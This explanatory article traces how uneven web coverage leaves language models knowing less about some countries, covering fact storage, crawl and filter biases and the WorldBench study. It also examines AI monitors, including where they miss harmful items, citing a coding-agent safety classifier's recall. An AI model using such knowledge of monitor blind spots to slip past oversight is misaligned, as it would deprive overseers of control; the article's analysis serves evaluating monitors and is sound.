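# Geographic knowledge gaps in large language models and what they mean for AI monitors

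## What a language model knows about a country, and what a monitor does

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that consists mostly of web pages. In the process it also learns many facts, such as which city is a country's capital, who won an election, and what a law forbids. Web pages cover some countries far better than others, and researchers who asked the same models comparable questions about many countries have often found knowledge gaps, which are differences in accuracy between countries.

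Gaps in a language model's knowledge of a country are a problem for people who ask it about that country. They may also affect people who never ask it anything, because companies now use language models as monitors, which check content or another model's output and flag anything false, harmful or against the rules. A monitor that works worldwide has to judge messages full of local names, laws and slang. Whether gaps in its knowledge lead to wrong decisions has to be tested separately from whether the gaps exist.

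### How a model stores a fact

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the layers, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The network learns facts through this process, without anyone entering them, because they improve its predictions. For example, a network predicts the next word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" better if its weights contain the name of the capital.

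*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how a model recalls a fact. An early attention layer combines the tokens of a name into a single representation at the name's last token. The feed-forward layers then behave much like a database, taking the name as a key and returning things associated with it. A late attention layer selects the association the sentence calls for, such as a country's capital rather than its population. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced this process, in part by blocking attention between positions in the text, and found stored associations as early as the network's lower layers.

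Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested each model on wordings it had not seen for that person, to distinguish knowledge of a fact from memorisation of a sentence. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued, and only after the plateau did they learn who was born where. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. People who appeared rarely in the training text limited how much the models learned overall. As soon as a model began to learn facts about people in its training text, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, though it was less confident about them than about familiar people.

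These models had 44 million weights and were trained on artificial text, so the numbers do not carry over to a commercial system. The pattern still suggests that a model missing a fact can give a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining. The model learned them through many small updates, which faded unless the fact was repeated.

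A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its own weights, without looking anything up. A model can store a fact without being able to state it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading either the original passage up to the missing word or the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they did not reason before answering. Reasoning before answering let the models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. The best models stored nearly as many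 obscure facts as popular ones, but they recalled the obscure ones less often, and the difference often exceeded 25%.

This result is encouraging because it suggests that models don't simply lack obscure facts, but every fact in the test appeared in Wikipedia. The weights may well contain nothing about a feud between two villages that only a local radio station covered.

A monitor's task also differs from a quiz because the monitor has to recognise a name or claim that someone else has already written. Calderon and colleagues found that questions that asked for a fact in reverse were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likewise separates recall from recognition and finds that they emerge at different points in training. A test that requires models to produce facts about a country may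 therefore underestimate how well they would work as monitors there.

The alternative to parametric knowledge is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a web search or a database and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the weights. *KScope* (2025) compared nine models with and without supporting text on four datasets. The text raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model on every dataset, though in some cases it seems to have confused the models into guessing. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that models often ignore a document that conflicts with what they learned in training.

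### Ignorance, weak language and prejudice

Suppose a monitor wrongly removes a post about a local politician written in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger. The monitor may lack the facts that the politician exists and that the nickname in the post is affectionate. It may have the facts but misread the Hausa. Or it may read the post correctly but treat it as threatening because its training text linked Hausa speakers with violence. The user sees the same removal in each case, but the remedies differ. A briefing on Nigerian politics would help with missing facts, and a good translation would help with the language, but neither would do much about prejudice.

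Researchers can separate the first two by asking the same question in two languages. The language effect is the accuracy a model loses when the question is in a language it handles less well, and the knowledge effect is the error that remains in a language it handles well. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, treats a failure as a sign of missing knowledge only if the model fails in both English and the local language, and finds that both causes contribute. It also compares how much accuracy drops from English to the local language on questions about the region and on questions with no regional content. If accuracy dropped 12 points on the regional questions and 10 points on the others (invented figures), weak general command of the language would account for most of the loss on regional questions, and only 2 points would be specific to those questions.

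Models give some facts correctly only when asked in the language in which people mostly write about them. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) argues that local languages often give models better access to local knowledge, but that the models' poorer command of those languages hides this advantage. Comparing a model's answers in English and the local language shows only the net result of these two effects. A correct answer in English is therefore fair evidence that the model knows a fact, but the model may also know facts that it gets wrong in English.

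Prejudice needs different tests, such as giving a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality. A model could answer every quiz question about a country correctly and still fail such a test. The main subject here is ignorance of countries. Language comes up where a study has to rule it out as the explanation, and prejudice comes up only briefly.

### What monitors do, and what they need to know

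Social media companies use monitors to moderate content. Some of these monitors are safety classifiers, which have learned to label text as safe or harmful, often by type of harm. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years, as each one proved consistently better than current methods. According to Meta, these systems can follow regional code words, slang and the meanings of emoji, among other things. People continue to make the riskiest decisions, such as final decisions on appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

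The local knowledge a monitor needs can be as ordinary as what things usually cost. In one of Meta's examples, its system caught a fake sporting goods shop from a real logo, a suspicious web address and unusually low prices. Recognizing an unusually low price requires knowing what people normally pay, which differs between Oslo and Accra. Slurs are harder still, since a word can be an insult in one country and a surname in another. Meta says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. That figure measures language coverage, and one language can span many countries. Some twenty countries use Spanish, each with its own parties, gangs and insults, and Meta does not break down its early test results by country.

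Checking claims puts heavier demands on a monitor. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write and rate Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts. AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025. X requires AI-proposed notes to include a source link and a label saying whether the post is potentially misleading. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest program, which they built for X, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It searches the web and X, drafts a note or declines to, and passes the draft through several filters. Human raters then decide whether the public sees it. In June 2026 the program wrote 52% of all notes that raters found helpful. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, put its share for September at 55%, spread over six accounts.

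To check a claim that a minister has resigned or that a new law bans a party, a model needs names, statutes and recent news. Search can supply all of these if the model identifies the claim as one to look up and finds a source that covers it. Miller and colleagues say that notes written by people often do best on topics that change fast or need "nuanced awareness", which would describe much of local politics.

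Names cause errors even in the simpler task of matching new statements to claims that fact-checkers have already checked. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, built a tool that does this by turning sentences into lists of numbers and comparing them. According to its *How AI can help fact checkers*, the tool often confused different people or places until the charity added a component that recognises names. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* describes how, when the charity adapted its tools for Arabic, local fact-checkers reviewed the output and helped refine how the system handled political context and cultural references.

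A judge is a model that grades another model's answers. For research, the study by Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, to grade more than 4 million responses as correct, incorrect, partially correct or impossible to grade. The judge was given the right answer each time, so it needed only enough knowledge to recognize, for example, that "Ivory Coast" and "Côte d'Ivoire" are the same place. Without a reference answer, a judge has to know the fact or look it up, and gaps in its knowledge can lead it to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

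The last kind of monitor watches AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists mass deletion of files, leaks of sensitive data and malicious code as the main targets. Catching these takes almost no knowledge of any country, because a command that wipes a folder does the same thing everywhere. Monitoring agents on other tasks may take more local knowledge. For example, a monitor that watched an assistant give advice on Kenyan tenancy law would need some knowledge of that law.

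### Misses, false alarms and recall

A message might read, "The Ridge Brothers meet at the old mill on Friday. Bring your cousins, boots provided." Anyone in the district would see that the Ridge Brothers, an armed group invented for this example, are recruiting. The monitor does not recognize the name, and nothing else in the text mentions weapons or violence, so the message reads like an invitation from a walking club and the monitor lets it through. Failing to flag a bad item is called a miss. If the monitor instead flagged every unfamiliar group with a meeting place, it would soon flag a real walking club, which would be a false alarm because the item is good.

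A monitor's recall is the share of bad items that it flags. It is unrelated to factual recall, which is a model's memory for facts. Suppose 1,000 messages from the district include 20 that recruit for the Ridge Brothers. The monitor flags 5 of the 20, because they happen to mention rifles, and also flags 10 harmless messages. Its recall is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, because it classified 975 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but that figure is nearly useless as a guide to whether it catches recruiters.

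In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6% recall). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89% recall) and missed 116. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

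An average over many countries can hide a failure in one of them. If the 20 Ridge Brothers messages were part of a worldwide test with 2,000 bad items, the monitor's 15 misses would lower its overall recall by less than one percentage point, even though it missed three in four of the district's recruitment messages.

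## How web text leaves models knowing less about some countries

A fact about a country can reach a model's weights only if someone puts it online, a crawler collects the page and the developers' filters keep it. Even then, the model may not learn the fact unless the training text repeats it often enough. Each of these steps can reduce what a model learns about a country, but by very different amounts.

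### Who publishes, and what a crawl collects

Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit has been building since 2007. In 2024 it held about 250 billion pages and was growing by three to five billion a month. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the archive is neither the entire web, as people sometimes describe it, nor a representative sample of it.

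*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to find out which countries the text in such a corpus comes from. It examined C4, which Google had used to train T5, one of the larger language models of the time. C4 contains 365 million English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. A crawled page rarely shows who wrote it, so Dodge and colleagues located each page's web server instead. They drew 175,000 web addresses at random and used a database to match each server's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, to a country.

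Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines have some of the world's largest English-speaking populations, yet India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. In the sample, that is roughly 90,000 pages from the United States, 3,000 from India, 90 from the Philippines, 50 from Pakistan and 30 from Nigeria.

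A server's location is weak evidence of which country a page's writer is from. A Lagos newspaper may rent space in a data centre in Virginia, and this method would then count it as American. Large websites also keep copies in several countries so that pages load faster. The tiny Nigerian count probably reflects where Nigerians host their websites as much as how much they write. The server's location also doesn't show what a page is about, since a Canadian blogger can write about a coup in Niger.

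A dataset's language does not reliably show which countries it represents. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which maps the countries that language datasets represent, does not use language alone to assign a dataset in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili to a country. Text from one or a few countries dominates the datasets in some widely used languages, while in others the text is spread more evenly across countries.

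A more direct approach is to count how often the text mentions each country. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the published training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of language models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million, although Brazil has about three times as many people.

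Such totals are a reasonable measure for facts that every country has one of, such as a capital or an inflation rate. Other facts, such as the names of mayors and local gangs, are more numerous in countries with more people, and for these, mentions per inhabitant may matter more. Luxembourg has about ten mentions per inhabitant, while China has about 0.3. Many mentions also carry little information. Ilyankou and colleagues estimated that 18.7% of the pages in Common Crawl contain a street address or map coordinates, and a model learns very little about Nigeria from "Lagos, Nigeria" at the foot of a shop's website.

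### What filters remove

Developers usually filter a web crawl before training on it. C4's rules cut the English pages in its snapshot from 1.1 billion to 365 million and removed almost nine-tenths of the text. One rule deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The same rule deleted 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English, compared with 6% of those it classified as White-aligned English. These dialects are from one country, but they illustrate how a filter can remove much of a group's writing even if none of its rules refer to that group.

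*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compared filters across world regions, using 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023. To locate the authors, software that recognises place names labelled each site with the country its "about" page mentioned most. The software found a country for 63% of the sites, whereas country endings in web addresses, such as .uk, would have covered only 10%. A manual check found that 91% of the labels were accurate. By this method, India had the third most sites, behind the United States and the United Kingdom.

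The researchers ran one more randomly chosen page from each site through ten filters that developers had used in building models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA. Five score a page by how closely it resembles text that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users link to. Four estimate whether the text is English. The last, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, applies fixed rules about length, repetition and common English words.

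The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern America and from Northern and Western Europe. Central Asia also lost only 26%. Some of the language filters had larger gaps between regions. CLD2, for example, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Part of the difference comes from what the sites are about. About 29% of Eastern Asian sites fell into a group about equipment and product quality, which several filters scored low. After Lucy and colleagues took topic into account, Asian pages still had the lowest English scores. Some of these pages mix languages or repeat the same content in translation, and most language filters score each page as a whole. The filters also misclassified some English text with many foreign names as another language. A country's scores had no significant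 relationship with its gross domestic product.

These differences are small compared with the differences in publishing. If a filter keeps 74% of one region's pages and 69% of another's, the second region loses about 7% of its size relative to the first. Five such filters could raise the loss to 30% if they acted independently, but Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so their results don't show whether they do. The effect on a model's knowledge also depends on which pages are removed. A pump manufacturer's catalogue contains few facts about China, while news sites, which several of the quality filters scored highly, contain more.

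C4 and the websites in Lucy and colleagues' study are now several years old. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined a different sign of where text comes from, its use of American or British English. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary. In each of six corpora, two of which they sampled, they counted how often each form appeared and averaged the American share across all pairs.

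| Corpus | Type of text | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (2015) | Books | 87% | 75% |
| C4 (2020) | Web pages | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | Web pages | 77% | 68% |
| Wikipedia (2024) | Encyclopedia | 73% | 61% |
| RedPajama (2024, sample) | Mixed | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma (2024, sample) | Mixed | 77% | 68% |

American forms make up at least as large a share of the newer web corpora as of C4. Nayeem and Rafiei also checked 21 datasets that developers use after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. American forms made up 76% of all occurrences in those datasets.

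This evidence is about varieties of English and is only loosely connected to facts about countries. An American aid agency's report on Kenya adds to the American share of spellings, but it also teaches a model about Kenya. British spellings are common in Britain, India, Nigeria and Australia, so the remaining quarter does not show how much any of these countries contributed. The audit does make it unlikely that Dodge and colleagues found American dominance only because of where servers are located.

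### How often a fact must appear

A model may not learn from a page even if the page is in its corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents from which a model could have learned the answer to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software to recognise the names in 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training corpora of several openly published models.

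The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000, an average gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The counts were rough. In a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

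Accuracy depended more on how often the two names appeared together than on how often either appeared alone. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A model may therefore not know a particular fact about a country even if its training corpus mentions that country often. For example, a corpus may mention Kenya millions of times but name a particular county's governor only twice.

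Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. To test whether the number of documents affects a model's accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document they had matched to those questions and trained the model again. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

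This is good but imperfect evidence that the documents caused the accuracy. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second training run was shorter and the model was slightly worse overall. That may explain part of the drop.

Kandpal and colleagues did not expect adding more web text to help much. They compared five corpora collected by different groups and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean an identical ranking). A second crawl is therefore likely to contain little about the same countries as the first.

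Trivia questions vary in many ways besides frequency. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) removed this variation by training models on biographies of invented people, in which every fact appeared equally often. The paper measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A birth date, one of 67,200 possible dates in the data, takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography takes about 50.

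The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million weights would hold the details of about four million people with 1,000 appearances per fact and two million with 100. Appearances count in any wording, so a single pass through a corpus can include thousands of appearances of a common fact and one of a rare fact.

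Later estimates of the maximum are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight. Even at 2 bits, by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, a model with 7 billion weights can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to be why today's large models miss a small country's basic facts. A more likely reason is that those facts are repeated too rarely in the training data.

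Repetition matters even more when useful facts are surrounded by useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk into the training data for every useful one. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when each fact had 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 when each had 1,000. Because junk does the most harm to facts that appear rarely, a filter that removes some Asian pages but far more spam could still leave a model knowing more about Asia.

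Real text is less orderly than invented biographies. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) recorded which person, place or thing each name and many of the pronouns in English Wikipedia referred to, then trained twelve small models on the text. Their records distinguish "Buffalo" the city from "Buffalo" the football team, and include passages that call the team only "the team". The researchers could therefore look up every training step whose text mentioned a given pair of people, places or things.

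The number of passages in which the subject and the answer appeared together predicted accuracy better than any other measure tested, including Wikipedia page views. One group of models answered 66% of the questions about pairs that often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concern obscure facts. Increasing a model's size from 170 million to 1 billion weights helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but made little difference for rarer facts.

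There was no sharp threshold, however. Between one saved copy of the largest model and the next, the model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in that stretch of training, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Gottesman and colleagues suggest that wording is part of the reason. For common facts, the model was more often right when the text had named both the subject and the answer instead of using pronouns or descriptions. If this holds more widely, models may learn less from local news than its volume suggests, because a newspaper in Accra doesn't need to add "of Ghana" each time it mentions the finance minister.

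### An example with invented counts

Suppose, using invented counts, that a crawl contains 1,350 pages that state Country A's adult literacy rate and 14 that state Country B's. The filters remove 26% of A's pages and 30% of B's, which leaves about 1,000 and 10. The ratio was 96 to 1 before filtering and is about 100 to 1 afterwards, so almost all of the difference comes from publishing. Country B may have published the figure more than 14 times, for instance in PDF tables that the crawl failed to turn into text.

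In one pass through the corpus, country A's rate appears about 1,000 times and country B's about 10 times. B's appearances are about a tenth of the training run apart, so the model may forget some of what it learned about the rate between them. Both rates also change from year to year. If the pages are spread evenly over five years, each year's figure appears 200 times for A and twice for B.

If these were trivia questions and the model were BLOOM, it would answer about 25% correctly for B, with ten documents, and perhaps 45% for A, with a hundred times as many. This is only a rough guide to newer models, but it shows how a gap in accuracy can be much smaller than the gap in coverage.

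The model will probably still answer for B. Like the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained, it may have learned only the general pattern and give a figure typical of B's region. That figure will be nearly right if B is a typical country but too low if B has just run a successful literacy campaign, and the model may state it just as confidently in either case.

When models compare countries, the direction of their errors can be easier to predict. Chan and colleagues trained small models, with 163 million weights, and asked them questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" At many points during training, they fitted a formula that predicted the model's choice from three factors: how often each country had appeared in the text so far, which country came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They then left out each factor in turn to see how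 much worse the predictions became.

Early in training, the models tended to choose the country the text mentioned more often, which in this case would be France. Later they tended to choose the country in a particular position in the question. They learned to compare the actual areas only when the researchers added enough sentences stating such comparisons. It was enough for these sentences to make up 0.1% of the training text, but at 0.01% the models kept choosing by position.

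Chan and colleagues also evened out how often the text mentioned each country. The early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This shows that the distribution of mentions helps cause the preference, although changing the mentions also changed the subjects of the text. The researchers give the example of replacing passages on American politics with ones about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

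The much larger OLMo-2 models, which had trained on ordinary text, went through similar stages. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never learned to compare areas, while those with 13 billion and 32 billion did. In 15 of 18 tests, the earliest saved copy of the largest version mostly chose the more frequently mentioned name. These included eight of the nine tests that asked for the smaller, lower or earlier item, where the better-known name is usually wrong. Some of this preference survived to the end of training in the small models, which remained more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequently mentioned country. Uneven coverage can therefore bias errors towards familiar countries as well as add random ones.

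### Stored, but not recalled

A model may answer a question about Country B incorrectly because the ten pages left no lasting trace in its weights, or because the trace exists but the question doesn't elicit it. The study of Wikipedia facts by Calderon and colleagues distinguishes these two causes, which call for different remedies.

The researchers asked each question eight times and counted a model as right if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. The difference between stored and known facts comes partly from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored if the model passed one of two tests, but as known only if it got all four questions right. Recall failures also contribute. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its stored facts even when the question ran in the same direction as the original text.

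Larger models mainly help by storing facts that smaller ones have not. In Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts missing from the weights fell from 85% in the version with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Over the same range, failures to recall stored facts made up a growing share of errors. If Country B's literacy rate is missing from a small model, a larger one trained on the same ten pages is more likely to store it, but may still fail to produce it when asked. A larger model still cannot learn a figure that is absent from its training text.

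When the leading models reasoned before answering, they recovered a large share of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. They may have worked out some of the unstored facts from other facts, or guessed them. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20 points on facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 11 points on facts from the most visited fifth, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5.

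The leading models could recall 10–20% of the facts only after reasoning, which adds time and expense. A monitor that screens millions of messages may have to work without it. Its knowledge of less-covered countries would then be closer to the weaker figures, although it has the advantage of seeing the names and claims in the messages.

These results make an earlier forecast look too pessimistic. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion weights, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Gemini-3-Pro has stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and definitions of rare, but today's models hold many facts that most readers never look up.

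It is less clear how far this good news extends to countries with little web coverage. Calderon and colleagues drew all their facts from Wikipedia and used page views to measure how well known each one was. However, Gottesman and colleagues found that page views predict accuracy less well than the number of passages containing the fact. Calderon and colleagues also left out facts that change over time, including unemployment rates, serving ministers and most of the other current information a model would need to check political claims.

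### Which links experiments have tested

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the training text and observe the effect on the model, and only the step from repetition to learning has been tested this way. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of exposures, and Chan and colleagues evened out mentions of countries. All of them used models far smaller than today's leading ones. Filters lack this kind of evidence. Lucy and colleagues ran real filters on real pages and measured what the filters removed, but did not train models on the results to see what knowledge was lost. The evidence on who publishes consists of counts, which change depending on how researchers decide where a page comes from.

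The distinction between stored and recalled facts is also based on an experiment, which varied the questions rather than the training. The same model could produce a fact when given the original passage or time to reason, but not otherwise. The finding that rarely viewed facts are harder to recall is a correlation.

Studies that trace models' output to web text across many countries are also correlational. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had an OLMo model with 7 billion weights complete sentences about the food and clothing of a neighbour from each of 110 cultures. They searched the model's training text for documents linking each culture to the items the model had named. The model seemed to have memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.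 For 65 of the cultures, it produced no memorised item of clothing. It often gave generic answers, such as a T-shirt, or items from a better-covered culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

Li and colleagues used the number of documents linking an item to a culture as part of their test for whether the item was memorised. Items from a culture with more documents have more chances to pass this test, which may have inflated the correlation.

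*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models predicted public perceptions more accurately for countries where more people use the internet and where income per person is higher. Internet use accounted for 8–24% of the variation between countries, depending on the model, and income for 11–27%, so most of the variation had other sources. Even the part that internet use and income account for may not come from the volume of web text, because rich and well-connected countries differ from others in many ways, including how often researchers survey their people.

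## WorldBench: twenty models asked for the same statistics about every country

The most direct way to find out whether models know less about some countries is to ask them the same questions about every country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) believed that *WorldBench* was the first study to do this systematically. Its 20 models all date from 2023 and were far weaker than today's, so the size of their errors is now mostly of historical interest. The unevenness persists in later models, since none of the eight that *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested got more than 31% of questions about Nigerian official statistics right.

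### The questions and the models

The World Bank, an international development lender, publishes statistics on nearly every country. Moayeri and colleagues chose 11 of them:

- population, GDP and output per worker
- unemployment and government spending on education
- maternal mortality and women's share of seats in parliament
- access to electricity and the share of energy from renewable sources
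- carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of land used for farming

On average, 202 countries had data for each statistic, which gave 2,225 questions per model. WorldBench asks the same questions about every country, whereas trivia tests may ask about one country's capital and another's minor poets.

Fifteen of the models were open and had 2.7 billion to 14 billion weights, including versions of Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen. The other five were commercial: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and two versions of a Cohere model, one of which could search the web. Averages over all 20 therefore mostly describe small models.

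Each prompt contained an instruction to reply with only a number, a worked example about Switzerland, and the question. This left the models no room to reason first. Calderon and colleagues later found that such reasoning helps most with obscure facts. A program extracted a number from 88.9% of the replies. The researchers checked 450 of the failures by hand and found that the model had given no usable number in 85.2% of them. The program had read the reply correctly for 98.7% of 945 randomly chosen numbers, but for only 93.7% of 825 answers with very large errors, so about one in sixteen of those errors came from misreading the reply.

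A more serious weakness is that the study dropped every reply without a number, including refusals. A model was scored on Chad's unemployment rate only if it gave a figure, so declining to answer carried no penalty. Moayeri and colleagues do not report how the dropped replies were spread across countries. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) sorts answers into five categories that separate honest refusals from confident fabrications. Changing the scoring rule in this way can change which regions score worst.

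The researchers used the average of the World Bank's figures for 2020 to 2022 as the correct answer. Using a single year instead would have changed that answer by 5.6% on average. Thirteen of the models came closest to the 2021 figures, which suggests that their knowledge was already slightly out of date.

### How the study scored an answer

If *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the true value, the error is

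|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

Suppose a country's unemployment rate is 8%. A model that answers 16% has an error of (16 − 8) / 16 = 0.5. A model that answers 4% has an error of (8 − 4) / 8, which is also 0.5, so doubling the true value and halving it count as equally wrong. The more common formula divides by the true value, which would give the overestimate an error of 1 and the underestimate 0.5. With that formula, a single very large overestimate could dominate an average. Under the study's formula, no error can exceed 1, and an answer ten times too high or ten times too low scores 0.9.

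This scale makes some questions about rich countries harder. If a country has 3 maternal deaths per 100,000 births and the model answers 6, the error is 0.5. If the true figure is 500 and the model answers 600, the error is only 0.17, although the answer is off by 100 deaths instead of 3. Questions about access to electricity are easier for rich countries, because nearly everyone there has it and a model can score perfectly by answering 100% without any knowledge of the particular country. An average over the 11 statistics therefore reflects both a model's knowledge of a country and how easy that country's figures are to guess.

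### The gaps between regions and income groups

Averaged over all models and statistics, the error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. For a country with 8% unemployment, an error of 0.316 means an answer of about 11.7% or 5.5%, and an error of 0.461 means about 14.8% or 4.3%. The error also rose at each step down the World Bank's four income groups, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones.

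The World Bank's North America region has only three members (the United States, Canada and Bermuda), which alone would be a weak basis for comparison. But Europe and Central Asia, with more than fifty members, scored almost the same. The gap between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa is wider when measured by medians, which outliers such as Bermuda affect less. The median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa in a comparison that left out GPT-4 to save money.

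Even if countries were divided into seven groups at random, some groups would have larger errors than others. To measure how big a gap chance would produce, the researchers randomly assigned countries to groups ten times and averaged the difference in error between the best and worst groups. For nearly every model, the real gaps were far larger than the random ones. All 20 models had a gap of at least 0.1 between their best and worst regions, and 16 had a gap that large between income groups. High-income countries had the lowest error in 19 models, and low-income countries had the highest in 18.

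The country with the largest error had nearly three times the error of the country with the smallest. This ratio is less reliable than the regional averages, because each country's score comes from at most 11 statistics, and among 200 countries some of the highest and lowest scores will be partly due to chance. But chance can hardly explain which countries had the smallest and largest errors. The 15 with the smallest errors were all high-income, and 13 were European. The 15 with the largest errors were all low-income, though only about one country in eight was in that group.

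### The Swiss example

The prompt caused part of the gap. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models with Colombia or Mali instead of Switzerland as the prompt's worked example.

| Example country in the prompt | Mean error, high-income countries | Mean error, low-income countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
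| Mali | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

WorldBench describes the gaps as slightly smaller with Mali and says that the effect is weaker for medians. This understates the change for income groups, where the gaps in means and medians both fell by more than half, the latter from 0.265 to 0.126. The Middle East and North Africa also replaced Sub-Saharan Africa as the region with the highest error, at 0.482 compared with 0.466.

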